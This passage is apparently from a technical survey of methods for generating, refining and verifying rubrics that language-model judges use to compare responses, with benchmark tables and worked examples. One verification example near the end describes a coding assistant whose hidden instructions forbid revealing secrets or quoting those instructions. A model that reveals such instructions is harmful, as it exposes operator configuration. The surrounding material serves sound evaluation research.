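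- Negative probing has the model write deliberately bad responses that the rubric might let through. A reviewer who sees only the prompt and one response lists its defects, and these become criteria. The reviewer is also a language model.
- Completeness probing has the model write a response that meets every criterion. A reviewer lists what a good answer would still need.

**Prune.** Rubricon deletes criteria with a clearly negative edge, along with any that a model judges an evasive or weak response could meet.

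The Add and Prune stages can run again on the result. Tkachenko and colleagues evaluated each step by using the rubric to rank eight new responses and comparing that ranking with the one from an expert's rubric. They compared the rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's tau. The table shows the average correlation over ProfBench, PRBench, HealthBench and ACE, a benchmark of consumer questions.

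| After this step | Average number of criteria | Correlation with expert rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| One draft (average of the five) | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Selecting a draft | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Adding by gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Adding by prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Adding by negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Adding by completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |
| A second round of adding and pruning | 32.3 | 0.428 |

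Choosing the draft with the best edge barely improved the results, which gives little support to the method's central measure. Gap fill and prompt coverage, which work by reading criteria and prompts, brought no improvement. The two probing steps, which write new responses and look for flaws in them, produced most of the improvement in the first round.

Results vary a good deal between the benchmarks in the average. ProfBench makes up a quarter of the average but has only 28 tasks, and its standard errors are around 0.08. On PRBench, which is more reliable with 656 tasks, the correlation rose from 0.421 for the selected draft to 0.516 after two rounds. On ACE, the first pruning reversed nearly all the gain from adding criteria.

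An example from Tkachenko and colleagues shows why added criteria need pruning. A user writes that a friend has eaten peanuts and has a swollen throat. Gap fill adds a criterion against stating with certainty that the condition is, or isn't, anaphylaxis (a life-threatening allergic reaction). Claude Sonnet 4.6 fails it by telling the user that this is anaphylaxis. Gemini 2.5 Flash passes by saying it "could be" and moves ahead of Claude, although Claude's response scores higher on the physicians' rubric. The correlation on this prompt falls from 0.613 to 0.420. Pruning removes this criterion and several others, and the correlation rises to 0.925. With only eight responses to rank, a few swaps in the ranking can cause changes of this size.

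### Testing each criterion on responses written for the purpose

Rubrics on Trial starts from an empty rubric and doesn't require sample responses to be supplied. In each round, the generator proposes a new criterion or a way to split an existing one. The model then writes responses with and without the proposed feature, and a comparator, also a language model, decides which are better.

Yang and colleagues consider a rubric good if training a model on it would improve the model. Training a model for every candidate rubric would take far too much compute, so they assume that training would produce responses that meet the rubric, write such responses directly, and compare them. They prove that this ranks rubrics the same way training would, provided that training makes the model meet every criterion while otherwise changing it as little as possible. Since real training doesn't fully satisfy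 these conditions, they also prove a version for models that don't always meet the rubric.

The proof also gives the expected benefit of a new criterion:

gain in average quality = (1 − p) × Δ

Here p is the share of responses meeting the current rubric that also meet the new criterion, and Δ is the difference in average quality between those that do and those that don't. If Δ is 2 points on a 10-point scale but 95% of these responses already meet the criterion, adding it raises average quality by only 0.1 points. This is a more exact version of the reasoning behind RRD's splitting rule, except that it also uses Δ to account for whether the criterion improves the response.

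Rubrics on Trial puts each proposed criterion through two tests. In the first, the model writes a response that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. In the second, the model writes the best response it can that does not meet the criterion, then edits it so that it does. All four responses must meet the rest of the rubric. The comparator sees the prompt and the two responses but not the rubric, and judges each pair twice. Rubrics on Trial accepts the criterion only if the response that meets it wins both tests.

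Yang and colleagues' example shows most clearly why the second test is needed. The question is which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the rubric so far has one criterion, "Selects (C) 29." The generator's next candidate criterion is that the response should check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps.

| Test | Meets the proposed criterion | Doesn't meet it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
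| Start with a response that meets it | Factorises 21, 27 and 33, then explains that 29 has no divisors except 1 and itself, and answers C | "Answer: (C)." | The response that meets it wins |
| Start with a response that doesn't | Says that 21, 27 and 33 are divisible by 3, then that 29 is not, and answers C | Says in one step that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3, and answers C | Tie |

In the first test, removing the two steps removed the whole explanation, so the comparator preferred the longer response because it gave a reason, not because it had two steps. With that test alone, the criterion would have entered the rubric and penalized any response that explained the answer in one sentence. The second test starts from a response that explains itself in another way. Splitting its reasoning into two steps brings no benefit, so the comparison is a tie and the criterion fails.

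"Selects (C) 29" would pass both tests, because a response that doesn't meet it has to give the wrong answer.

Yang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The figures are average preference accuracy over nine sets of pairs from JudgeBench, RM-Bench and the hard chat section of RewardBench.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 71.07% |
| A single round of revision, tested on responses | 73.41% |
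| Several rounds, comparing the text of the rubrics | 74.28% |
| Several rounds, only the test that starts with a response meeting the criterion | 76.11% |
| Several rounds, only the test that starts with a response not meeting it | 77.25% |
| Full method | 79.24% |

Both tests help, but the test that starts from a response that doesn't meet the criterion achieves most of the gain alone, so a team on a tight budget could drop the other. On JudgeBench's coding tasks, however, both single-test versions beat the full method. Yang and colleagues warn that the comparator may misjudge responses it can't check, such as complex code, and suggest running the code instead.

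They also tested directly whether models can judge a rubric by reading it. A strong model added one harmful but reasonable-looking criterion to a sound rubric. A comparator then had to pick the sound version, using either the text of both rubrics or responses written to fit each one. Each percentage comes from 200 rubric pairs, with half credit for ties.

| Comparator | What it compared | RubricBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA |
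|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Rubrics | 72% | 40% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Responses | 84% | 91% | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Rubrics | 36% | 15% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Responses | 77% | 76% | 65% |

In five of the six results from reading the rubrics, the models did worse than guessing. The harmful version always has one more criterion than the sound one, so the models may just prefer longer rubrics, in which case the results exaggerate how badly they read rubrics in general. But the same preference would also affect a generator that reviews its own draft, each time it considers adding a criterion. Rubricon's results also suggest this preference.

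The size of the improvement depends heavily on the models. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash did all the writing and comparing, the full method raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 67.3% to 78.8%. With GPT-4.1 in those roles, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 64.0%. These results all used GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. When Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite replaced it, DeepSeek's directly prompted rubrics reached 77.7% without any refinement. A better verifier is therefore worth trying before a more elaborate generator.

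### How many criteria to keep

RRD and Rubricon both make rubrics longer. Shen and colleagues give a formula that explains when this should help. Suppose that a rubric has m criteria of equal weight, each of which points towards the better response a little more often than not. Let μ be the strength of that tendency, σ² the variance of the noise in each criterion's verdict, and ρ the correlation between the noise in any two of them. The chance of picking the wrong response is then at most

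exp(−m μ² / (2σ² [1 + (m − 1)ρ]))

If μ²/σ² is 0.1 and the criteria are independent (ρ = 0), going from 7 criteria to 20 lowers this upper limit from 0.70 to 0.37. If ρ is 0.3 instead, the limit falls only from 0.88 to 0.86, and adding more criteria can't bring it below about 0.85. More criteria therefore help if they measure something new. The formula also assumes that every criterion points the right way, which a generator cannot guarantee.

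Tkachenko and colleagues pooled all the criteria from Rubricon's five drafts without removing duplicates, which gave 103 criteria on average. The pooled criteria had a correlation of 0.402 with expert rubrics, compared with 0.364 for the selected draft. The finished Rubricon rubrics reached 0.428 with less than a third as many criteria as the pooled set.

Merging drafts is another way to limit the number of criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method for judging generated and edited images that starts from pairs labelled by people. For each pair, a vision-language model drafts five rubrics explaining why the preferred image won. It then checks whether each rubric leads it to the human label, revises those that fail and discards any it can't repair. Finally, a language model merges the remaining rubrics, which were written for single prompts, into one reusable rubric for the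 whole task. On four sets of image preferences, three judges agreed with people 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points more often with these rubrics than without them. That comparison does not isolate the effect of merging, and the results may not hold for preferences about text.

### Inputs and costs

The number of model calls varies widely between methods. The estimates below follow from the published settings and exclude the calls needed to generate sample responses.

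| Method | Inputs besides the prompt | Approximate calls per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting, TICK, RocketEval | None | 1 |
| CheckEval | Dimensions chosen by people | Few, plus the time of the people choosing |
| RubricRAG | Existing rubrics for similar prompts | 1, plus a search |
| RRD | 8 responses from strong models, and responses from a stronger and a weaker model for the filter | About 60 checks in the first round, then more for each split and filter |
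| Chasing the Tail | Up to 16 responses from strong models | 5 to write and revise, 64 to score the pool |
| Rubricon | 5 responses from a stronger model, 3 from a weaker one | About 2,500 checks to select a draft, then more to refine it |
| Rubrics on Trial | None | About 90 over ten rounds, plus checks and retries |

Auto-Rubric as Reward doesn't fit the table, since it needs labelled pairs but writes its rubric only once per task.

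Rubricon's figure comes from checking five drafts of about 20 criteria each against eight responses, three times over. Each check is a cheap call to a small model that answers yes or no, but most of the checks seem unnecessary. Tkachenko and colleagues found that their verifier, GPT-5 mini, gave the same verdict on 97.2% of criteria across repeated runs. Checking once instead of three times would cut the cost by two thirds and probably change the results little. Keeping the first draft instead of selecting among five would save most of the remaining cost and lower the correlation by about 0.005, but gap fill would then have no spare drafts to draw on.

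The estimate for Rubrics on Trial assumes one new criterion per round, with four responses to write or edit and four comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off while tokens and time kept growing, so it is sensible to limit the number of rounds. Longer rubrics also take more compute with every use. After two rounds, Rubricon's rubrics for ProfBench average 42 criteria, and the verifier needs a separate call for each criterion on every response it scores.

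Good sample responses may be harder to get than computing time. RRD lost much of its advantage when its samples came only from the model that wrote the rubric, and Chasing the Tail improved when its samples came from a better model. Evaluators can easily get responses from a larger model when they compare small models, but they have to rely on probing, synthetic comparisons or experts when they evaluate the strongest model available.

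## Learning rubrics from preference data

Labelled preference pairs provide evidence about what people prefer, which a prompt alone doesn't. If people keep choosing the response that expresses uncertainty, a model that compares the responses in each pair can detect the pattern and write it as a criterion. Researchers use this evidence either to extract a single reusable rubric from a whole dataset or to train a model that writes a new rubric for every prompt. The single rubric suits a team that wants to read and edit its entire standard on one page.

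### Extracting one rubric from many pairs

Inverse Constitutional AI starts with preference judgments and looks for a small set of principles that would explain them. This reverses Constitutional AI, in which a model judges responses using principles written by people. AutoRule has a model reason about why one response beat the other and extracts rules from that reasoning. CritiQ also extracts verbal criteria from human comparisons, but it is designed to judge the quality of training data, not of chatbot responses.

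These methods produce rubrics of very different lengths. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari et al., 2026) ran them on the same four preference datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer3 and Arena-Expert. Inverse Constitutional AI returned two to four criteria per dataset, CritiQ returned from one (on HH-RLHF) to ten, and AutoRule returned 19 to 33.

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, which checks its criteria against the preference labels as it generates them. For each pair, a model drafts a rubric to explain why the preferred response won, and a judge applies the rubric to the same pair. If the judge picks the wrong response, the model revises the rubric and tries again, up to ten times. After every ten pairs, Auto-Rubric pools the new criteria with those it has kept and selects a varied subset. The image-judging method in *Auto-Rubric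 as Reward* uses a similar draft-and-revise loop.

To measure variety, it turns each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places criteria with similar meanings close together. It then calculates the coding rate of the set:

C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²n))

Here n is the number of criteria, E is the matrix of their embeddings, I is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The determinant grows as the embeddings point in more varied directions. If every embedding has length 1, a rubric with one criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. The table shows how much a second criterion would add.

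| Second criterion | Cosine similarity to the first | Coding rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeat of the first | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A close relative | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| An unrelated criterion | 0 | 1.10 | 0.29 |

Adding a repeat of one criterion to a set of two unrelated criteria would lower the rate slightly, from 1.10 to 1.07, because the formula divides by n. Auto-Rubric keeps adding whichever criterion brings the largest gain and stops when the gains run out. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after 70 preference pairs with about 60 criteria and then grouped them under five headings.

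Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences and that most preference data is redundant, which is a generous reading of their results. The stopping rule shows that new pairs had stopped producing criteria with new meanings, as measured by embeddings, but not that the 60 criteria explain people's choices. Much of the judge's performance also didn't depend on the rubric. Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on RewardBench 2 without any rubric and 80.9% with this one, so the 70 pairs added 6.5 points.

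The coding rate also does not measure how often a criterion comes up. An unusual criterion that explains one pair adds more variety than a sensible one that resembles its neighbours. Even so, selecting by coding rate beat selecting at random by 3.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.3 on RM-Bench, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

### How PReMISE finds its criteria

PReMISE favours criteria that recur. Roy and colleagues give it 1,000 pairs from a dataset, and it works through them as follows.

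1. For each pair, a model names 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses differ and scores both responses on each one from 0 to 10.
2. An embedding model converts the criteria to vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups those with similar vectors. It splits any group that grows too large.
3. Within each group, a language model looks for criteria that measure the same thing. It may merge two criteria only if no response could score high on one and low on the other. Accuracy about biology and accuracy about SQL, a database language, therefore stay separate. It merges at most five criteria at a time.
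4. The model rewrites each merged set as one criterion, which inherits the number of original candidates behind it. Criteria that match nothing carry over unchanged.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the pool is small enough, a round shrinks it by less than 5%, or ten rounds have passed.
6. PReMISE discards criteria with too few candidates behind them, filters out generic ones and selects the final rubric from the rest.

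On UltraFeedback, the pool shrank from 3,151 candidate criteria to 2,239, then 1,212, then 711. With at least five criteria per pair, 1,000 pairs should have produced at least 5,000 candidates, so the 3,151 presumably came from fewer pairs or had already been partly cleaned. Only 40 of the 711 were each backed by at least ten candidates, and the final 20 come from those 40.

About 94% of the merged criteria had little support. The strict merging rule must explain part of this, but it also suggests that many of the differences a model lists between two responses are specific to that pair and don't belong in a reusable rubric.

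The last step balances support against variety with a rule called maximal marginal relevance. In its standard form, the rule repeatedly picks the criterion with the highest value of

λ × log(number of candidates behind it) − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any criterion already picked)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Taking the logarithm stops the commonest criteria from dominating: going from 10 candidates to 20 counts for as much as going from 100 to 200. A well-supported criterion can still lose to a rarer one if it nearly duplicates something already in the rubric.

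### Dropping criteria that don't favour the preferred response

A criterion can separate the responses in many pairs without predicting which of them people prefer. Roy and colleagues use length as their example. One response is usually longer than the other, so a model that lists differences will often mention length or brevity, and the criterion will gather a lot of support. But if the shorter response wins only about half the time, rewarding brevity doesn't help the judge predict which response people prefer.

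PReMISE therefore has an optional second selection step. It scores both responses in each discovery pair on every well-supported criterion, and keeps a criterion only if the share of pairs in which the preferred response scores higher reaches a threshold. Here is an invented example with a threshold of 55%.

| Criterion | Pairs where the scores differ | Preferred response scores higher | Share | Decision |
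|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every stated instruction | 400 | 292 | 73% | Keep |
| Is brief | 700 | 357 | 51% | Drop |
| Uses headings and bullet points | 300 | 96 | 32% | Drop |

Brevity would rank first by frequency alone, but the step removes it. Across Roy and colleagues' datasets and judges, the step raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

The third criterion usually favours the rejected response, so its reverse ("avoids headings and bullet points") would favour the preferred response in 68% of these pairs. PReMISE drops such criteria and never rewrites them. Someone using the method by hand should check the dropped criteria for ones like this, then decide whether people dislike headings themselves or whether headings just tend to appear in bad responses.

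The threshold is also reliable only with enough pairs. A useless criterion that separates only 100 pairs has an 18% chance of reaching 55% by luck, so a few are likely to pass when 40 criteria are tested. With 700 pairs, the chance for each useless criterion falls below 1%.

A quality can matter even if the preferred response shows more of it in only about half of comparisons. Brevity may help a lot in an explanation for someone's grandparents and do harm in a legal memo, and an average over both kinds of prompt would hide these effects. A reusable rubric can only express this difference by adding conditions to the criterion, while a prompt-specific rubric can include brevity as a criterion where the user wants a short response.

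### Training a model to write rubrics

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe the most complete method for training a prompt-specific rubric generator. They build a dataset of prompts with rubrics, then use it to train one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues take their preference pairs from six public datasets, and the labels come from different sources. For UltraFeedback, they treat the response GPT-4 scored highest as preferred and the one it scored lowest as rejected. In a dataset of prompts with precise instructions, code checks which responses follow them. For science and medical prompts, the researchers generate new responses with several small models and rank them with two existing reward models.

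GPT-4.1-mini then writes a rubric for each prompt with the responses in view and the better one marked. The OpenRubrics paper calls this contrastive rubric generation. It has three steps:

- **Extract the explicit requirements.** Anything the user directly asked for, such as a length or a format, becomes a hard rule.
- **Find the differences.** The model lists specific ways in which the preferred response is better.
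- **Generalise them.** The model turns each difference into a principle, a broader quality such as sound reasoning or a consistent tone.

One RewardBench prompt asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Its rubric has three hard rules: describe a vivid and unique character, use strong imagery, and stay under two paragraphs. The rubric also has five principles, which include using original expressions and avoiding unnecessary elaboration. Two judges without such a rubric preferred a longer response that broke the paragraph limit. The judge with the rubric identified the violation and chose the other response.

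The instructions for the third step forbid mentioning names, facts or topics. If the preferred response was better because it correctly called Zeus a myth, the rubric may refer to accuracy only in general terms. *Chasing the Tail* recommends the opposite, putting the correct answer in the criterion. The ban probably exists because the trained generator will have to write rubrics from the prompt alone and can hardly predict details that appear only in the responses.

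The next step is a label-consistency filter, in which a judge reads the prompt, the rubric and the two responses and picks a winner. If its choice differs from the label, the filter excludes the rubric from the training set. When a prompt has more than two responses, the filter first applies a looser test, which requires the judge's choices to match at least half the labels among all possible pairs. Four responses make six pairs, so three correct choices are enough, which is what guessing would achieve on average. The filter then discards the individual pairs that the judge got wrong.

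Liu, Xu and colleagues use the resulting dataset of about 35,600 examples to train Rubric-RM, which consists of two separate copies of Qwen3-8B, a generator and a judge. The generator takes only the prompt and learns to reproduce the filtered rubric word by word. The judge takes the prompt, the rubric and both responses, and learns to reproduce the verdict with its reasoning. In the judge's training examples, the first step is to find the most objective rule in the rubric and check it.

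Because the rubric generator and the judge are separate models, a team can store the rubric for a prompt and reuse it on any number of response pairs, or let a person correct it before the judge uses it. But the generator is trained to match GPT-4.1-mini's rubrics, so it gets no feedback on whether its own rubrics lead the judge to the right response.

### What later methods change

In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), a different group despite the similar names, keep the two-model design but change how the training rubrics are made. They complain that most rubrics in existing datasets have seven or more criteria, many of which add nothing. In their method, a large model, Qwen3-235B, first profiles each response separately. It chooses the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logic or safety, and for each one quotes the part of the prompt that sets a requirement and the passage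 of the response that meets or breaks it. It then writes a short rubric that explains the difference between the two profiles, and the rubric goes through the same kind of label filter.

The quotations seem to help, since a version that skipped this examination scored an average of 6.8 points lower across three benchmarks. CDRRM also needs little data. The main generator was trained on 3,000 pairs from OpenRubrics, and increasing the training data from 1,000 to 12,000 pairs raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points.

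CDRRM also differs from Rubric-RM in the input to its rubric generator. The generator receives both responses during training, and the published examples suggest that it receives them at judging time too. In one example, a user asks for an executive summary of a website, and one response breaks off mid-sentence. The first rule in the generated rubric is that the summary must not be cut off mid-sentence. A rubric written from the prompt alone would be very unlikely to include that rule.

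Rubric-ARM, from several of the researchers behind OpenRubrics, gives the generator the feedback it lacked. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, start with a generator and a judge trained by imitation, as in Rubric-RM. They then train both by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when the judge's verdict matches the label and 0 when it doesn't. The two models take turns:

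1. The generator stays fixed and writes one rubric for each prompt. The judge practises on these stored rubrics. It also earns a small reward for the right format, which means addressing every criterion before it gives a verdict.
2. The judge stays fixed. The generator writes new rubrics, the judge uses each one once, and the generator earns the reward if the verdict is correct.
3. The cycle repeats with a fresh part of the data.

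If both models were trained at once, neither would have a stable target, because a good rubric might receive no reward while the judge was changing. The judge is trained first because its training signal is less noisy. If it reaches the right verdict with probability p under a given rubric, the noise in its updates is proportional to p(1 − p). The generator's updates contain that noise plus the noise from p varying between rubrics for the same prompt. Xu, Liu and colleagues prove that the generator's updates are noisier in total, assuming its gradients aren't much smaller than the judge's.

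Their experiments support the training order less strongly than the averages suggest. Training the generator first lowered average accuracy over ten test sets from 74.8% to 72.4%, and removing the format reward lowered it to 72.6%. About three quarters of each drop comes from one test set, the precise-instruction prompts of RewardBench 2, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4% and 25.6% respectively. On the other nine, each change lowered average accuracy by less than a point.

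| | Rubric-RM | CDRRM | Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the generator sees in training | Prompt | Prompt and both responses | Prompt |
| How the generator learns | Imitates filtered rubrics | Imitates filtered rubrics | Imitation, then a reward for correct verdicts |
| How the judge learns | Separately, by imitation | Not at all, or separately by imitation | In alternation with the generator |
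| Role of the label | Guides the writing and filters the result | Guides the writing and filters the result | The same at first, then supplies the reward |

### A matching verdict is weak evidence for a reason

Auto-Rubric, OpenRubrics and CDRRM all check a rubric by testing whether a judge using it picks the response labelled as better, and Rubric-ARM uses the same check as a reward. All four methods assume that a criterion that reproduces a preference is a valid reason for it.

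The check is easy to pass on a single pair. A judge that ignored the rubric and guessed would match the label half the time, so the filter would let through half of all useless rubrics. Retries make the check even easier to pass. Xie and colleagues report that Auto-Rubric's rubrics reach more than 90% accuracy on their own pairs within three to five rounds of revision, and they take this as a sign of quality. But a guessing judge would match the label at least once on 88% of pairs within three attempts and on 97% within five. Real judges don't guess independently on each attempt, so these percentages aren't estimates of what happened, but they show that a high pass rate after several attempts is weak evidence of quality.

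Xie and colleagues also measured accuracy on other data, which is a better test. They compared rubrics written in one pass, rubrics revised without checking the preference label, and rubrics revised until they matched the label.

| How the model produced the rubrics | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| Revision without the label check | 82.0% | 85.8% |
| Revision with the label check | 82.3% | 88.1% |

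The label check earned its place on RM-Bench. On RewardBench 2, revising without it did almost as well.

A rubric may reproduce labels reliably by rewarding a feature that only correlates with quality. Suppose that the preferred response to a medical question gives the correct diagnosis and is also longer. "Explains the condition in depth" and "gives the correct diagnosis" both pick the right response, but only the second would still work if the incorrect response were longer. The filter doesn't distinguish between them. Doing so requires changing one feature at a time, as in the paired edits of *Rubrics on Trial*, or using a set of pairs in which the correct response is not always the longer one.

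Liu, Yan and colleagues deleted random criteria from the training rubrics, retrained the judge and found that its accuracy stayed within 0.42 points of the original 95.65%. They conclude that many criteria are redundant. They may be right, but a judge that had learned to ignore the rubric and compare the responses directly would have given the same result. Swapping in the rubric of an unrelated prompt would distinguish between the two explanations. If accuracy stayed as high, the judge's verdicts would not depend on the criteria.

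### Wrong labels and invented reasons

Preference labels can be wrong, so a filter that keeps only rubrics that agree with them can remove good ones. How much this matters depends on whether the rubrics' author saw the labels. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled, and an author who hasn't seen the labels writes rubrics that lead the judge to the better response 85% of the time. The filter then keeps 680 correctly labelled pairs and 30 mislabelled ones, which reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 4%.

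Now suppose that the rubric's author knows the label, as in contrastive generation, and can write a rubric to support it for 95% of the correct labels and 70% of the wrong ones. Then 760 correctly labeled pairs and 140 wrongly labeled pairs pass, so wrong labels still make up 16% of the remaining data. The percentages are invented, but the difference is real, because a rubric's agreement with the label is no longer an independent check once its author has seen the label. Repeatedly revising a rubric until it fits the label will also justify many wrong labels.

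The mistakes that rubrics inherit from preference labels depend on where the labels came from. Rubrics learned from UltraFeedback explain GPT-4's scores. For its science and medical prompts, OpenRubrics explains the rankings of two scalar reward models. If those models favour long responses, the rubrics will contain plausible-sounding reasons to favour length too. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit such biases. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring UltraFeedback responses should reduce outright errors because the gap between their scores is wide, but it also teaches the generator easy distinctions. Another option is to use expert labels, as in QSRG, which generates rubrics for individual queries and was trained on 5,651 expert-labelled pairs.

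Rationalisation is a problem even when the label is right, because a model that has to explain a choice will produce an explanation whether or not it can find the true one. This is why RubricBench's annotators write their criteria before seeing any responses. A simple way to measure the severity of the problem is to tell the generator that the rejected response won and check how often the resulting rubrics pass the filter. If rubrics from reversed labels pass nearly as often as those from true labels, the filter is mainly measuring how well the model can justify either choice.

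Some of these methods partly protect against criteria invented to justify a known preference. PReMISE's second selection step tests each criterion on many pairs, and a criterion invented for one pair will seldom hold for hundreds. In Rubric-ARM's reinforcement learning, the generator isn't given the responses, so it can't tailor a criterion to the winner. Neither method protects against a bias that runs through the whole dataset. If annotators usually picked the longer answer to history questions, the generator will be rewarded for criteria that require thoroughness in history answers.

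### Writing without the responses

Rubric-RM's generator is trained to imitate rubrics that GPT-4.1-mini wrote when given both the prompt and the responses, but the generator gets only the prompt. It can recover the hard rules, because they come from the prompt, but it can't predict that one of the responses to a particular question would invent a source or stop halfway through. When the same kind of prompt appears in training with many different principles, the generator can imitate them most reliably by writing the most common ones.

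The published examples show signs of this. Rubric-RM's rubric for a question about investing in carbon capture includes "a balanced analysis" of benefits and challenges as a criterion, which is sensible. Rubric-ARM's rubric for the question of whether a thumb war is violent also includes "a balanced analysis", of multiple perspectives, though the user probably wanted to hear that thumb wars are harmless. Rubric-ARM still judged the pair correctly because its rubric had a hard rule that the response must address thumb wars, which the rejected response didn't do.

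Reinforcement learning is the most direct remedy, since it trains the generator under the conditions in which it will be used. A rubric full of safe generalities earns a reward only if it helps the judge, so training favours specific criteria where the prompt allows them. CDRRM avoids the mismatch if its generator sees the responses at judging time, but each pair then gets its own rubric. A team can't prepare that rubric in advance or use it to compare a third response fairly, and a generator that has detected the truncated summary has in effect already chosen the winner. Such a system needs a no-rubric baseline in which the same generator names the winner directly.

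Whichever approach a team chooses, it should test the rubric generator on new prompts, with the same inputs the generator will have in use. The filtered training rubrics can't serve as evidence that the generator works, because the filter kept only those that reproduce the labels.

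## Scoring responses against a rubric

A verifier checks which of the rubric's criteria each response meets, and a rule then uses the results to select the preferred response.

### How accurately models check one criterion

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on checking one criterion at a time. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 instances, each with an AI agent's output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. The outputs in 1,615 instances are research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The other 843 instances use records of coding sessions, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every instance independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. The researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

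The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the 18 models. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on criteria the output meets and its accuracy on criteria the output fails, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

| Verifier | Research reports | Coding sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
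| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, on average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models are about as accurate as one human annotator. Peng and colleagues had already removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so accuracy on an unfiltered rubric is probably lower. Small error rates also add up. Comparing two responses on five criteria takes ten checks. If each check is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are right only 60% of the time. Many of those errors won't change which response wins, but some will.

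In most of the errors that Peng and colleagues inspected, the verifier either accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added a requirement that wasn't in the criterion. Sometimes it evaluated something other than the criterion. In one example, a coding assistant's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secrets or to mention this rule. A user asks for a secret key, and the assistant refuses by citing the rule. The criterion requires that the assistant not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The verifier marks the criterion as met because the assistant kept the key secret.

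Models also differ in strictness. On a fifth of the data, telling the verifier to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. A team that changes its verifier should therefore retest its instructions.

RubricEval, a benchmark from Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, covers more ordinary instruction-following. It has 3,486 instances, with criteria that people wrote or checked and responses from open models. Models supplied the labels:

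1. Four judges checked each response against its whole list of criteria. The researchers dropped every criterion on which all four agreed.
2. The judges checked the remaining criteria one at a time. Those on which they now agreed became the Easy set.
3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' arguments about the rest. Where both reached the same verdict, the criterion went into the Hard set.

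GPT-4o, a common judge in such benchmarks, scored 84.4% on Easy and 56.0% on Hard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7% on Hard, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%. o3's first place means little because o3 helped set the labels. People agreed with the labels on only 85% of a sample of 160, so label errors may account for part of every model's shortfall. The first step also removed the uncontroversial criteria, so these scores understate how well models check a typical criterion.

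Graded criteria are much harder to score. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three inexpensive language-model judges with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. It tests them on 5,003 combinations of a response and a criterion, drawn from seven datasets with human judgments. The table shows how often each judge exactly matched the human label on four of the datasets.

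| Judge | Health replies (yes or no) | Chemistry answers (yes or no) | Learners' essays (graded) | Assistant replies (graded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (decision model) | 77.1% | 81.0% | 13.4% | 48.6% |
| Perplexity's Decider (decision model) | 75.4% | 80.3% | 47.1% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 77.8% | 14.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 76.1% | 29.8% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4% | 79.2% | 15.0% | 46.8% |

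On the essays, all the judges except the Decider gave far lower grades than people did. Human raters put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while none of those judges put more than about 4% there. On the graded assistant replies, guessing the same grade every time would have scored 60.0%. Only the Decider beat that, and its training data included labels from the same dataset. These results support using yes-or-no criteria, or at least grades with an example of each level.

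The language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models and took 5 to 350 times as long, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of its 27 comparisons with the judges. A decision model seems like a sensible default for large volumes of routine checks.

### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once

On a sample of RubricEval, GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it checked each criterion in a separate call and 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once. Qwen2.5-32B scored 77.4% and 69.9%. The true gaps are probably smaller, because Pan, Lin and colleagues kept only criteria that had caused disagreement when judges read the whole list, and many of their labels came from judges who read one criterion at a time.

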